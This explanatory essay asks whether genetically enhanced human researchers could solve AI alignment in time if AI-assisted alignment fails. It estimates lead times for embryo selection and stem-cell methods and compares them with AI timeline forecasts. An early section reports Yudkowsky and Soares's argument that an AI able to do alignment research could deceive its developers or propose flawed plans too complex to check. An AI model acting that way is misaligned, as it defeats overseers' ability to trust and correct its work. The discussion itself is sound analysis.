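# If AI cannot help align AI, would there still be time to raise more intelligent researchers?

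## What is the hedge, and what is the objection to it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as they grow more capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes alignment techniques in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, as methods that let people reliably control, steer and trust AI systems. He thinks current techniques will not work on AI smarter than its makers. Much of today's training depends on people judging a system's answers, and people who cannot follow an answer can easily approve a bad one.

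The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which nobody has built yet. When OpenAI set up a team for the problem in 2023, it asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human intent" (quoted in *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*). Researchers disagree widely about how hard this is. The position paper *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) argues that it is achievable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is near the other extreme. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so the first attempt to align one would have to succeed.

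### Handing the problem to AI

AI-assisted alignment means using AI systems to do much of the research on making more capable AI systems safe. It appeals to researchers who doubt they can solve the problem themselves and whose AI systems take over more of their work every year. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace the idea from OpenAI's superalignment team, which has since collapsed, to Anthropic, where it now seems to be central to the company's strategy.

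They expect it to fail, mainly because of the level of ability required. In seventy years, human scientists have made only a little progress on understanding intelligence well enough to craft it. They argue that an AI able to finish that job would be smart enough to deceive the people it works for, so its developers would need to have solved alignment before they could trust it.

They also argue that nobody has a stock of correct solutions to train an AI on, and that nobody can reliably tell a sound proposal from a flawed one. Developers can keep asking for new proposals until they no longer see anything wrong, but this favours proposals too complicated for them to fault, which may still be flawed. Developers who catch the AI offering bad plans still won't necessarily know how to make it stop.

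The argument is strong if alignment research needs a single insight beyond the reach of the best living scientists. But if the research breaks up into many smaller steps that people can test one at a time, weaker and safer AI systems might do most of it. Aschenbrenner leans partly toward the second view. He calls himself optimistic and expects easy empirical gains to solve part of the problem.

"Failure of AI assistance" here means that AI-assisted alignment does not produce a sound way to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. This includes cases where the AIs deceive their users, produce work that nobody can check, or are on the right track but run out of time.

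### Handing it to smarter people

If AI cannot help align AI, perhaps more intelligent humans could. Generational enhancement means raising intelligence by choosing or changing genes before birth, so the benefit comes when the children are grown. Its best-known advocate in this debate is the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he spent seven years at MIRI and came away convinced that nobody, himself included, is smart enough to solve alignment. In late 2024, according to Mother Jones (2026), he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which is not connected to UC Berkeley, to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos.

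Benson-Tilsen calls the approach "reprogenetics", which he defines in *New cause area* (2026) as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use quantitative reasoning to decide how to do good. The project also promotes reprogenetics for medical reasons, since the same techniques would lower the risk of many diseases. But its funding page, Manifund's *Human intelligence amplification Berkeley Genomics Project*, gives the main purpose as producing smarter people who can solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen wants any parents who so choose to be able to safely have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, which he equates roughly with one-in-a-million ability.

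MIRI's leaders have wanted something similar for years, though not specifically through embryos. In a footnote to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute reported that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted it to enhance human cognition first, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Their later call for collaborators, If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, has reading lists for genetic engineering before birth and for adult enhancement (raising adults' intelligence by gene therapy, brain implants or other means). Benson-Tilsen wrote several of the listed articles.

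Smarter humans might succeed where smarter machines would not, partly because people have some grounds to trust them. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned": an enhanced researcher would have the same kind of brain and the same basic social motives as everyone else, and would need to be only a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. They also hope that such people would be better at knowing when they are wrong. They think today's alignment researchers are in much the same position as medieval alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did.

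This makes the proposal a hedge, at least to some extent. People fund a hedge because it would help if the main plan failed, and it is most valuable when it isn't vulnerable to the same problems. Deceptive or uncheckable AI helpers would not harm a human genetics programme. But if superintelligence arrived very early, both the plan to use AI helpers and the plan to raise more intelligent researchers would fail.

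The word "hedge" fits some supporters of enhancement better than others. In the strict sense, it fits those who think AI assistance has a fair chance of working and want a backup in case it fails. Benson-Tilsen uses the language of portfolios in his *FAQ* (2026), asking whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate intelligence amplification. But he and MIRI expect AI-assisted alignment to fail, rather than regarding it as a good main plan that needs a backup.

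### The condition for a payoff

Two durations decide whether the cover is any good. Lead time is the number of years from today until enhanced people have produced usable alignment results. Time left is the number of years from today until somebody builds superintelligence, after which further alignment research comes too late. The hedge can pay only if AI assistance fails and time left exceeds lead time. Writing T for time left and L for lead time, the chance of being in a world where it can pay is

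P(AI assistance fails) × P(T > L, given that AI assistance fails).

The second factor needs particular attention because it is the chance of having enough time in worlds where AI assistance has failed, which can differ a good deal from the chance of having enough time overall.

Lead time includes the years the children will need to do the work once they grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades on the problem. Restraint, meaning any pause, slowdown or ban that delays superintelligence, lengthens the time left. Benson-Tilsen points out that if humanity has a single long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer.

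The condition is necessary but far from sufficient. Enhanced people might also find alignment too hard, or go to work for AI companies, as several readers objected under the *FAQ*. One possible benefit does not depend on this condition. If people came to believe that human intelligence could deliver the cures and prosperity they now hope to get from AI, some of the motive for building dangerous AI might fade before any enhanced child had grown up. Benson-Tilsen raises this possibility but presumes the effect is not very large.

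### The objection, and three claims inside it

Benson-Tilsen gives the standard objection in the *FAQ*, and he gives it fairly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within a decade or two; a cohort of brilliant children born today would by then be still in school, or at best just starting to contribute; so the reduction in risk is small, and anyone who wants smarter humans should work on adults. He uses "AGI" in a demanding sense, for an AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, so his time until AGI is close to what is here called time left. He grants much of the objection. If AGI comes within 15 years, he writes, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless". His quarrel is with people who are confident that it will. Tens of people, by his count, have given him short timelines as a main reason for doubting that the technology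 would help. (A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level.)

A reader made the same case in a comment under *New cause area*. The reader called time the biggest hurdle, estimating that people born with enhanced intelligence would need at least 20 to 25 years to become active researchers. If AGI arrived within 15 years, the reader noted, they would not be ready at the critical moment. The reader still thought it reasonable to spend some money on enhancement as a secondary strategy and "a sort of hedge investment".

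Even Yudkowsky seems to hold a version of the objection. In a comment on the *FAQ*, another reader recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky favoured gene therapy for adult volunteers because babies take too long to grow up. This account is second-hand, but it fits with MIRI's habit of not relying on embryos.

People who say that enhancement comes too late may be asserting any of three things:

1. Time is probably too short in general: time left is likely to be less than lead time, whatever happens with AI assistance.
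2. Time is shorter still in the worlds where AI assistance fails. This is a claim about correlation.
3. Time is long enough only under restraint: without a pause, slowdown or ban, lead time will exceed time left.

A table with invented numbers shows how much the claim about a general shortage of time can differ from the claim about correlation. It sorts 100 equally likely futures by whether AI assistance works and whether enhanced people have time to contribute.

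| | Time is enough | Time is too short |
|---|---|---|
| **AI assistance works** | 10 futures: nobody needs the hedge | 40 futures: nobody needs the hedge |
| **AI assistance fails** | 10 futures: the hedge can pay | 40 futures: enhanced people come too late |

Time is too short in 80 of the 100 futures, so claim (1) is true. Claim (2) is false, because time is too short in 40 of the 50 futures where AI assistance works and in 40 of the 50 where it fails. In this example the hedge would probably run out of time, but a funder who learned that AI assistance had failed would have no reason to think that more or less likely.

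The same totals could be divided differently among the cells. Suppose there is enough time in 18 of the futures where AI assistance works and in only 2 where it fails. Time is still too short in 80 of the 100 futures, so a forecaster asked for a general timeline would give the same answer as before. But the chance of having enough time once AI assistance has failed drops from one in five to one in 25, and the hedge loses four-fifths of its remaining value. This is what it would mean for the insurance to fail when it is needed. The correlation could also run the other way, with AI assistance failing in 18 of the 20 futures that have enough time, and then general timelines would make the hedge look worse than it is.

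Claim (3) is about what moves futures from the right-hand column to the left. Some of the strongest believers in enhancement make this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, and that even researchers well past Einstein's level would probably not solve alignment quickly under the pressure of an arms race. They want the AI companies shut down first. Benson-Tilsen noted in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) that Yudkowsky's version of the plan assumes somebody has already delayed AGI.

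He does not go that far. Mother Jones reports that he puts the odds of the AI catastrophe he fears by 2050 at around 20 percent, which in his view leaves time for enhancement to help. Yet he too ranks a pause as the top priority, and he asks what a pause is for if nobody uses it to prepare a lasting way out. In a remark that a reader reposted under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that 30 to 50 years of hard work would get this civilisation to alignment without intelligence augmentation first. If both men are right, a pause and enhancement are each worth much less without the other.

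Claims (2) and (3) can also conflict. If a public failure of AI assistance made governments more willing to impose a long pause, there might be more time in the worlds where the hedge is needed than in those where it isn't.

The objection in the *FAQ* and the comment under *New cause area* are both mainly arguments for claim (1). They compare one forecast of AGI with the years a child needs to grow up, and neither addresses whether that forecast should change once AI assistance is known to have failed. The correlation has had little direct study, perhaps because it hardly matters to the people who write most about enhancement. Suppose AI assistance fails in 95 futures out of 100 and there is enough time in 20. Even if all five successes are in futures with enough time, 15 of the 95 failures also have enough time, which is about 16 percent, compared with 20 percent overall. The correlation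 therefore makes little difference to someone who is nearly certain that AI assistance will fail. It matters far more to a funder who expects failure in only 20 futures out of 100. Four of those 20 would leave time for the hedge to work if there were no correlation, but a strong enough correlation would reduce that number to zero.

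## How long would it take for enhanced children to help?

The lead time has five stages: developing the technique, pregnancy, childhood, training as a researcher, and doing research until it produces something usable. Most of the disagreement is about the first stage, because "enhancement" covers both a service that companies already sell and several methods that don't yet work in humans.

### Choosing among embryos

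A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. Embryo selection lets parents use genetic predictions to choose which one to implant, without changing any genes. A company reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as height or intelligence.

The gains in intelligence are small, though they seem to be growing. In September 2026 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics launched a model and claimed that, by its scores, the highest and lowest of ten embryos differ by an average of 14.3 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) cites a more useful comparison from the company's white paper, in which the top embryo scores about 7 points above the average in a batch of ten and about 5 points above it in a batch of five. A 2019 study in *Cell* had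 put those gains at about 3 and 2.5 points.

Results from two companies give some reason to believe the new figures. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, and because siblings have the same parents, differences between families cannot inflate the result. The score accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, after a correction for the unreliability of a short test. Herasight, a competitor, has a similar result. Its paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, gives a within-family association of about 0.45, which when squared is about 20 percent of the variance.

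The claim also fits an older estimate. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis based on science from 2016 and 2017, estimated that picking the best of ten embryos on common genetic variants could add at most 9 points. The gain rises with the square root of the share of genetic variance that a score captures. Nucleus claims to capture 62 percent, which would give a gain of about 7 points (9 × √0.62).

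Both companies have something to sell, however. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine thinks clinics should not use polygenic screening yet. The watchdog's complaint is compatible with a real average gain, since a score this weak will often rank two embryos in the wrong order but still do better than choosing at random.

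Selecting from more embryos does not get much further. If the predicted scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the expected gain from taking the best of n embryos is

gain = σ × e(n),

where e(n) is how far above average, in standard deviations, the largest of n random draws tends to be. For ten embryos e(n) is about 1.54, so Nucleus's 7 points imply that σ is roughly 4.6. With 100 embryos the gain would be about 12 points, with 1,000 about 15, and with a million only about 23. Benson-Tilsen's target of about 175 is 75 points above the population average.

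A 7-point shift would still matter at the extremes. A million children selected for an extra 7 points would include about nine with one-in-a-million ability, compared with about one among a million ordinary children. But City News Service's *Super babies?*, drawing on *Washington Post* reporting, puts the number of screened children worldwide only in the hundreds as of 2025, with the oldest just over five. Not all of their parents were selecting for intelligence. The article gives the price of a full cycle as $50,000 to $200,000, although one couple in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* paid about $10,000 for the screening alone.

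### Methods that could do much more

The supporters of enhancement are therefore counting on something stronger. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen describes a route with two components. The first is a way of making eggs and sperm from stem cells in the laboratory, or some other way of giving a cell's DNA the chemical marks that a normal embryo needs. The second is a way of pushing the genome a long way in a chosen direction, for which he has three candidates:

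- Repeated selection: a laboratory makes eggs or sperm from the best-scoring cells, selects among the results and starts again, without waiting for anybody to grow up.
- Chromosome selection: the laboratory picks out the best-scoring individual chromosomes and brings them together in one cell.
- Repeated gene editing: the laboratory changes many variants directly, a few at a time.

He lists all three as future technologies. Repeating selection over several rounds gets past the limit on ordinary embryo selection. If each round had 100 candidates and gained 12 points, six or seven rounds would add about 75, although later rounds would probably gain less as the useful variation ran out.

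Benson-Tilsen thinks that the genetics is already good enough, because billions of living people provide the data, and that most of the remaining work is in stem-cell biology. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, he said the first generation of children would very likely gain two standard deviations (30 IQ points) and pretty likely gain three to six. His main doubt is whether the benefits of many favourable genetic variants level off when one person has them all.

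A commenter under the *FAQ* thinks this doubt is far more serious. The commenter argues that the existing evidence covers only small effects within the normal human range, and that it would be a grave error to assume these effects still add up, without side effects, far outside that range. Measuring those side effects would take decades. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody needs to test the whole procedure by raising children first, because natural human variation already provides the evidence. That seems reasonable for a child within the range of people who have lived, but much less so for one six standard deviations above the mean.

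### Eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2026

Laboratory-made eggs are the best-documented part of the stronger route. The usual method is to turn blood or skin cells into stem cells that can become any tissue, turn those into the precursors of eggs and sperm, and then guide the precursors through meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes. According to Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, reliable protocols for the first human precursor cells date from 2015, and the share of stem cells that become precursors still varies from about 1 to 40 percent between batches.

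Meiosis has been a major obstacle. The Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish* reports that Church's laboratory got human cells about two-thirds of the way through it. In June 2026 the Californian company Conception announced that it had grown early human eggs, or primary oocytes, from a blood sample. It grows them inside "mini-ovaries", small balls of cells that imitate the organ. These eggs are not yet mature enough to fertilise. According to Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the company's collaborator Katsuhiko Hayashi made usable eggs from mouse skin cells in 2016, and the pups were healthy, but ten years later the human version has reached only an early stage.

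The company's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, is careful about dates. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) reports that when a woman asked him online whether she should hold off freezing more of her eggs, he replied that freezing was probably still a good idea. He said that a lot of work remains before the company would consider clinical trials, and that the safety data might not justify them.

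A team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shorter route. It put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes. The team produced 82 eggs this way, and about 9 percent of them, once fertilised, developed for five or six days, when a clinic would normally transfer an embryo. But Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana* reports that every embryo had chromosome errors. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who led the work, thinks it will take at least a decade to perfect the technique and show that it is safe. His colleague Paula Amato also says it will be at least ten years before patients benefit, in Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025). Smithsonian Magazine reports that Amander Clark, a developmental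 biologist at UCLA, said it was unclear whether the process is compatible with human development at all. The method also uses up a donor egg for every egg it makes, which would be a serious drawback for anyone hoping to select among thousands.

Sperm may come sooner. Paterna Biosciences (2026) said in May that it had grown functional human sperm outside the body and used them to form embryos. It hopes to enter its first markets in 2029. But Paterna starts from stem cells in a man's testicle. This helps infertile men but does little for repeated selection, which would have to start with cells from an embryo or a laboratory culture. Researchers who start from an earlier stage have made less progress. A team at the University of Pennsylvania reprogrammed adult human cells and transplanted them into mice, where some began meiosis but none matured into sperm, according to EARA's *Human and monkey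 stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Hayashi told a conference in 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from producing viable human sperm, Femtech World reported.

These dates are for fertility treatments, not strong enhancement. A fertility treatment needs one healthy egg or sperm, while a clinic offering repeated selection would need large numbers of them and a reliable way to repeat the process several times. Ten years is about the shortest estimate for strong enhancement that fits what these scientists say, and only if work on the selection methods proceeds at the same time.

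Most estimates of the whole task are longer. An enhancement researcher who writes as kman said in the AI Futures Project discussion that germline engineering (changing the genes that a child will inherit) is "quite likely to work within the next couple decades". If "quite likely" means roughly a 75% chance by 2046, the chance would reach 50% somewhat earlier, perhaps after 15 years. One sceptic of the whole approach estimates that it will take 15 to 30 years before anyone could use it widely, partly because artificial wombs and cheap, accurate editing of many genes are a long way off. The hedge doesn't require artificial wombs, though, because they matter only for producing children in enormous numbers.

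### Growing up, training and doing the work

An IVF cycle and pregnancy take about a year. Benson-Tilsen estimates that the children would take at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, and the reader of *New cause area* allowed 20 to 25 years for them to become active researchers.

Enhanced children who became researchers might still need years to solve a problem that has defeated everyone else. Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity, but Andrew Wiles was 41 when he completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), the economist Benjamin Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors were about six years older when they did their most important work at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and that they started producing major ideas about eight years later in life. He attributes this to each generation having more to learn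 before it can add anything.

This might apply less to alignment, a young field with few established results to master. Very able children can also start early. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2013 that mathematically gifted students who had skipped grades tended to earn their degrees and publish their first papers sooner than similar students who had not. Enhanced people could conceivably do serious work at 18, but planning on it would be risky, because some of what Yudkowsky and Soares want from them, such as knowing when they are wrong, may depend on experience as well as ability.

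The length of the final stage is the hardest to estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares say "years or decades", and nobody has a good way to narrow that down for a problem that today's researchers barely know how to approach. Smaller numbers of enhanced people would presumably take longer. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology available at scale partly because wisdom, creativity and persistence also matter and are probably harder to increase than intelligence, so some of the enhanced children would have to have them by luck. Lead time should therefore be counted from the birth of a fairly large group of children, which might come several years after the first enhanced baby.

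### Adding up the stages

The table counts from late 2026. The figures are rough, and those for training and research involve a good deal of guesswork.

| Stage | Short | Middle | Long | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a strong technique | 10 years | 15 years | 30 years | Short: the Oregon team's minimum for patients. Middle: kman's view in the AI Futures Project discussion. Long: the sceptic's upper figure |
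| IVF and pregnancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ordinary medical practice |
| Growing up | 15 | 18 | 20 | The range in the *FAQ* |
| Training | 3 | 6 | 10 | Middle: fits the reader's 20 to 25 years in all. Long: allows for the later start that Jones found |
| Alignment research | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yudkowsky and Soares's "years or decades" |
| **Total** | **32 years** | **50 years** | **81 years** | |
| **Year of usable results** | **2058** | **2076** | **2107** | |

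The shortest and longest totals are less likely than they look, because every stage would have to be short, or every stage long. But the stages are not entirely independent, so these extremes are more likely than chance alone would make them. Public hostility, for example, could delay the technique and also reduce the number of parents who use it, and fewer researchers would then take longer over the work.

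The middle total of 50 years is close to what people on both sides of the argument assume. The sceptic who allows 15 to 30 years for the technology adds at least 20 for the children to grow up and some more for the research, for a total of 40 or 50. Benson-Tilsen's worked examples in the *FAQ* compare a world saved after 40 years with one saved after 50. So the two sides seem to disagree less about how long the plan would take than about how likely AI is to leave that much time.

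Embryo selection would skip the first row and bring the totals down to 22, 35 and 51 years. Some children selected this way are already in school, which could save another few years. But the gain in intelligence is much smaller, so embryo selection is a much weaker hedge. Very large numbers of parents would need to take part before it produced many exceptional researchers.

The table leaves out one possible delay. Regulators or parents might want to see how the first strongly enhanced children turn out before many more are born. Waiting until the first children were 15 would raise the middle total from 50 years to 65.

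Some people want to enhance the whole population, not only a group of brilliant researchers, and that would take even longer. In the AI Futures Project discussion, kman argued that a world whose average IQ was three standard deviations higher would have options that nobody today is aware of. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered that this would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely fast, since most people would accept the technology only after the first children had reached adulthood. He thought it very unlikely even within 60 years. His objection applies to changing the whole population, since producing thousands of enhanced researchers would not require most people's acceptance.

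### Could AI speed it up?

AI can probably shorten the time in the first row of the table. Conception already uses deep learning to compare its cells with a large atlas of human ovary data. Stem-cell biology suits this kind of help because researchers can see fairly quickly whether a change to a protocol worked. AI-designed biology is also starting to reach patients. The *New York Times* reported in October 2026, in an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, that scientists had treated a person with AI-designed viruses for the first time.

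But treating one very sick patient is easier to justify than creating a healthy child by an untried method. Scientists would want to see animals born, grow up and have young of their own. AI cannot speed up a pregnancy, and with monkeys the whole process takes years no matter how good the software is.

If AI cut the development of the technique from 15 years to five, the middle total would drop from 50 years to 40. If AI tools also halved the time the enhanced researchers needed, it would drop to 35. (An AI that cannot be trusted to solve alignment might still run experiments or check proofs.) But even if a perfect technique existed today and the enhanced researchers solved the problem on their first day of work, birth, childhood and training would still take 25 years on the middle figures and 19 on the short ones. AI tutors might shorten the training by a year or two, but not much more.

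### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen writes in the *FAQ* that he would work on this if he thought anybody could strongly enhance adults within a couple of decades, and that he would probably drop reprogenetics to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he doubts that adult enhancement would be any faster than reprogenetics, and he expects it to take decades.

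His main reason is the lack of data. Genetic studies can include enormous numbers of people whose genes already differ, but nobody has comparable data on the effects of altering an adult brain. A researcher who tried a treatment might wait a year for a single data point. The volunteer might need months or years to learn to use a new ability, and might do better on the second intelligence test merely from having taken the first. Animal experiments are little help because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. If many experiments have to be done one after another, and each takes a year or more, they could easily take two decades.

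The adult brain is also a difficult target. It has lost many of its long-range connections and much of its ability to form new structures, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver anything to billions of cells at once. A laboratory that edits an embryo, or the stem cell it will come from, needs to reach only one cell. Some genes associated with intelligence may have most of their effect in childhood, so changing them at 30 might achieve little. Parents who want healthy children also provide a large market for reproductive technology, while adult brain editing has no comparable market.

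Kman, who co-wrote the best-known proposal for editing adults' genes with GeneSmith, now has much less confidence in it. The proposal argued that editing many genes in the brain might raise adult intelligence significantly. In the AI Futures Project discussion, kman called that post "very overly optimistic" and said the plan would need big breakthroughs both in editing and in delivering the editing tools to the brain. Kman thinks a small project could not make progress on those, and that adult enhancement in general now looks a lot harder than germline engineering. Kman has not given up on adult enhancement, and is starting an organisation that will spend its first year mapping out possible methods.

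Brain implants would not require reprogenetics, but Benson-Tilsen expects each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes to take several years of research, and strong enhancement might need several such increases. He and Kokotajlo both doubted a reader's suggestion that implants could raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation, or copying a mind into a computer, would work but would take longer than reprogenetics and be very dangerous. A map of the brain's wiring would not be enough, because the copied neurons would also have to behave like the originals.

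These are good reasons to think adult enhancement is hard, but weaker reasons to think it would be slower than enhancing children. On the middle figures, the first sizeable group of genetically enhanced researchers would be ready to start work 40 years from now. Trained adults could start soon after treatment, so scientists could spend more than 35 years developing a method for adults and still finish first. Even "decades" would often be quick enough. The main argument against adult enhancement is that it may never work well. Benson-Tilsen makes this point too, saying he sees a clear path to strong enhancement before birth but none for adults. A funder who expects to have several decades might reasonably prefer the clearer path. If there are only 20 years left, the only genetically enhanced researchers would be children from embryo selection who are already born or soon will be, and even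 they would barely have started their careers.

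## How much time do current AI forecasts leave?

Even on the shortest estimates, strong enhancement takes 32 years to produce results. Its value as a hedge therefore depends on the chance that nobody has built superintelligence 30 years or more from now, and forecasters rarely publish that probability. Most give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose median is 2040 might be sure of the date to within five years, which would make the hedge nearly worthless, or might see a one-in-three chance that the wait lasts past 2080, which could make it very valuable.

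Most forecasters also predict something weaker than superintelligence, and many allow for governments slowing AI down. We have to adjust their forecasts for both to estimate the chances that superintelligence still won't exist in late 2046, 2056 and 2066 if nothing restrains AI development.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

The AI Futures Project comes closest to making the right assumption. Since August 2026, its forecasters have predicted what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that April update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts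 slightly again in August.

A simple version of the August model shows where such dates come from. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts the uplift at about 2 today, thinks that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and thinks that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

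5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. The starting value is very uncertain, but this hardly matters to the hedge. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, the date would move to 2030. To get a delay of 30 years, the trend itself has to break.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts automated coders and superintelligence separately. The time between them depends on takeoff speed, and the group expects a fairly quick takeoff. In the group's fictional scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in, but the scenario gives no probability for that date. The group seems to have moved towards earlier dates since then, because *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like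 the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, built a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of no automated coder by January 2035, and the hedge depends on how quickly that chance shrinks over the next two decades.

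In Halstead's forecast, the chance that there is still no automated coder falls from 40% in 2030 to 20% in 2035. If it kept halving every five years, it would be about 4% in late 2046 and 1% in late 2056. But this probably understates the time left. If there were still no automated coder in 2035, the trends behind the forecast would have failed, perhaps because researchers lacked some important idea, and the automated coder would no longer look imminent. If its chance of arriving were only 3% in each year after 2035, the chance that there was still none in 2056 would be about 10%. Halstead makes neither extrapolation, and they differ so much that we can infer little about 2056 from a forecast for 2035.

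### What the expert surveys leave

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and successful forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

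People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying by the condition's 80% probability gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not from 2050 to about 2057. Interpolating between the published points gives a chance of roughly 67% that the panel will not have agreed by late 2046, 52% by late 2056 and 39% by late 2066. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, and no single expert necessarily holds this set of views. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median of 2047.

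These numbers are far higher than anything Halstead's forecast suggests. Superintelligence should come later than AGI in this sense, which would raise them further, but several considerations point the other way:

- The panel did not have to assume that AI development goes ahead unrestrained. Some of the chance of a late date presumably comes from regulation.
- The question is about what panelists will agree on. Experts could go on arguing for years about a system that already meets the definition. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of a similar confusion between what panelists would say and what would be true.
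- The panel seems to expect slower progress than has occurred. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, measured in human working time, with 80% success. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Superforecasters have also changed their forecasts a lot. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, they gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Their latest answers imply a little over 40%, although the two questions defined success differently.

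AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed many more AI researchers. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 usable responses date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, down from 2047 a year earlier. But the researchers gave a median of 2098 for when machines could take over every occupation.

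AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence and full automation in nearly the same way. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans without help. Full automation means that, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. It makes little sense to expect the second 56 years after the first. The survey's organisers say they do not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording probably explain part of it.

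A median alone cannot give the chance of a late arrival. A median of 2042 implies only that the chance of arrival after 2056 is below 50%, and one of 2098 only that it is above 50%. Researchers can draw full probability curves from the survey's raw answers, but only by making many assumptions. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to choose a curve to fit them and a way to combine the respondents' curves. These choices probably matter most for forecasts decades out, which are the ones relevant to the hedge.

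The sample also has problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But the organisers think they reached too few people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. If those people know something others don't, the dates may be too late.

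Human-level AI could also arrive long before superintelligence. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap, which would give the hedge plenty of time even if human-level AI came in the 2030s. Few people who expect AI to automate AI research would accept a gap that long.

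In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus listed a forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". That date suggests little time, but like the AI Impacts survey, it does not show how many forecasters see a serious chance that such a system will not arrive before the 2050s.

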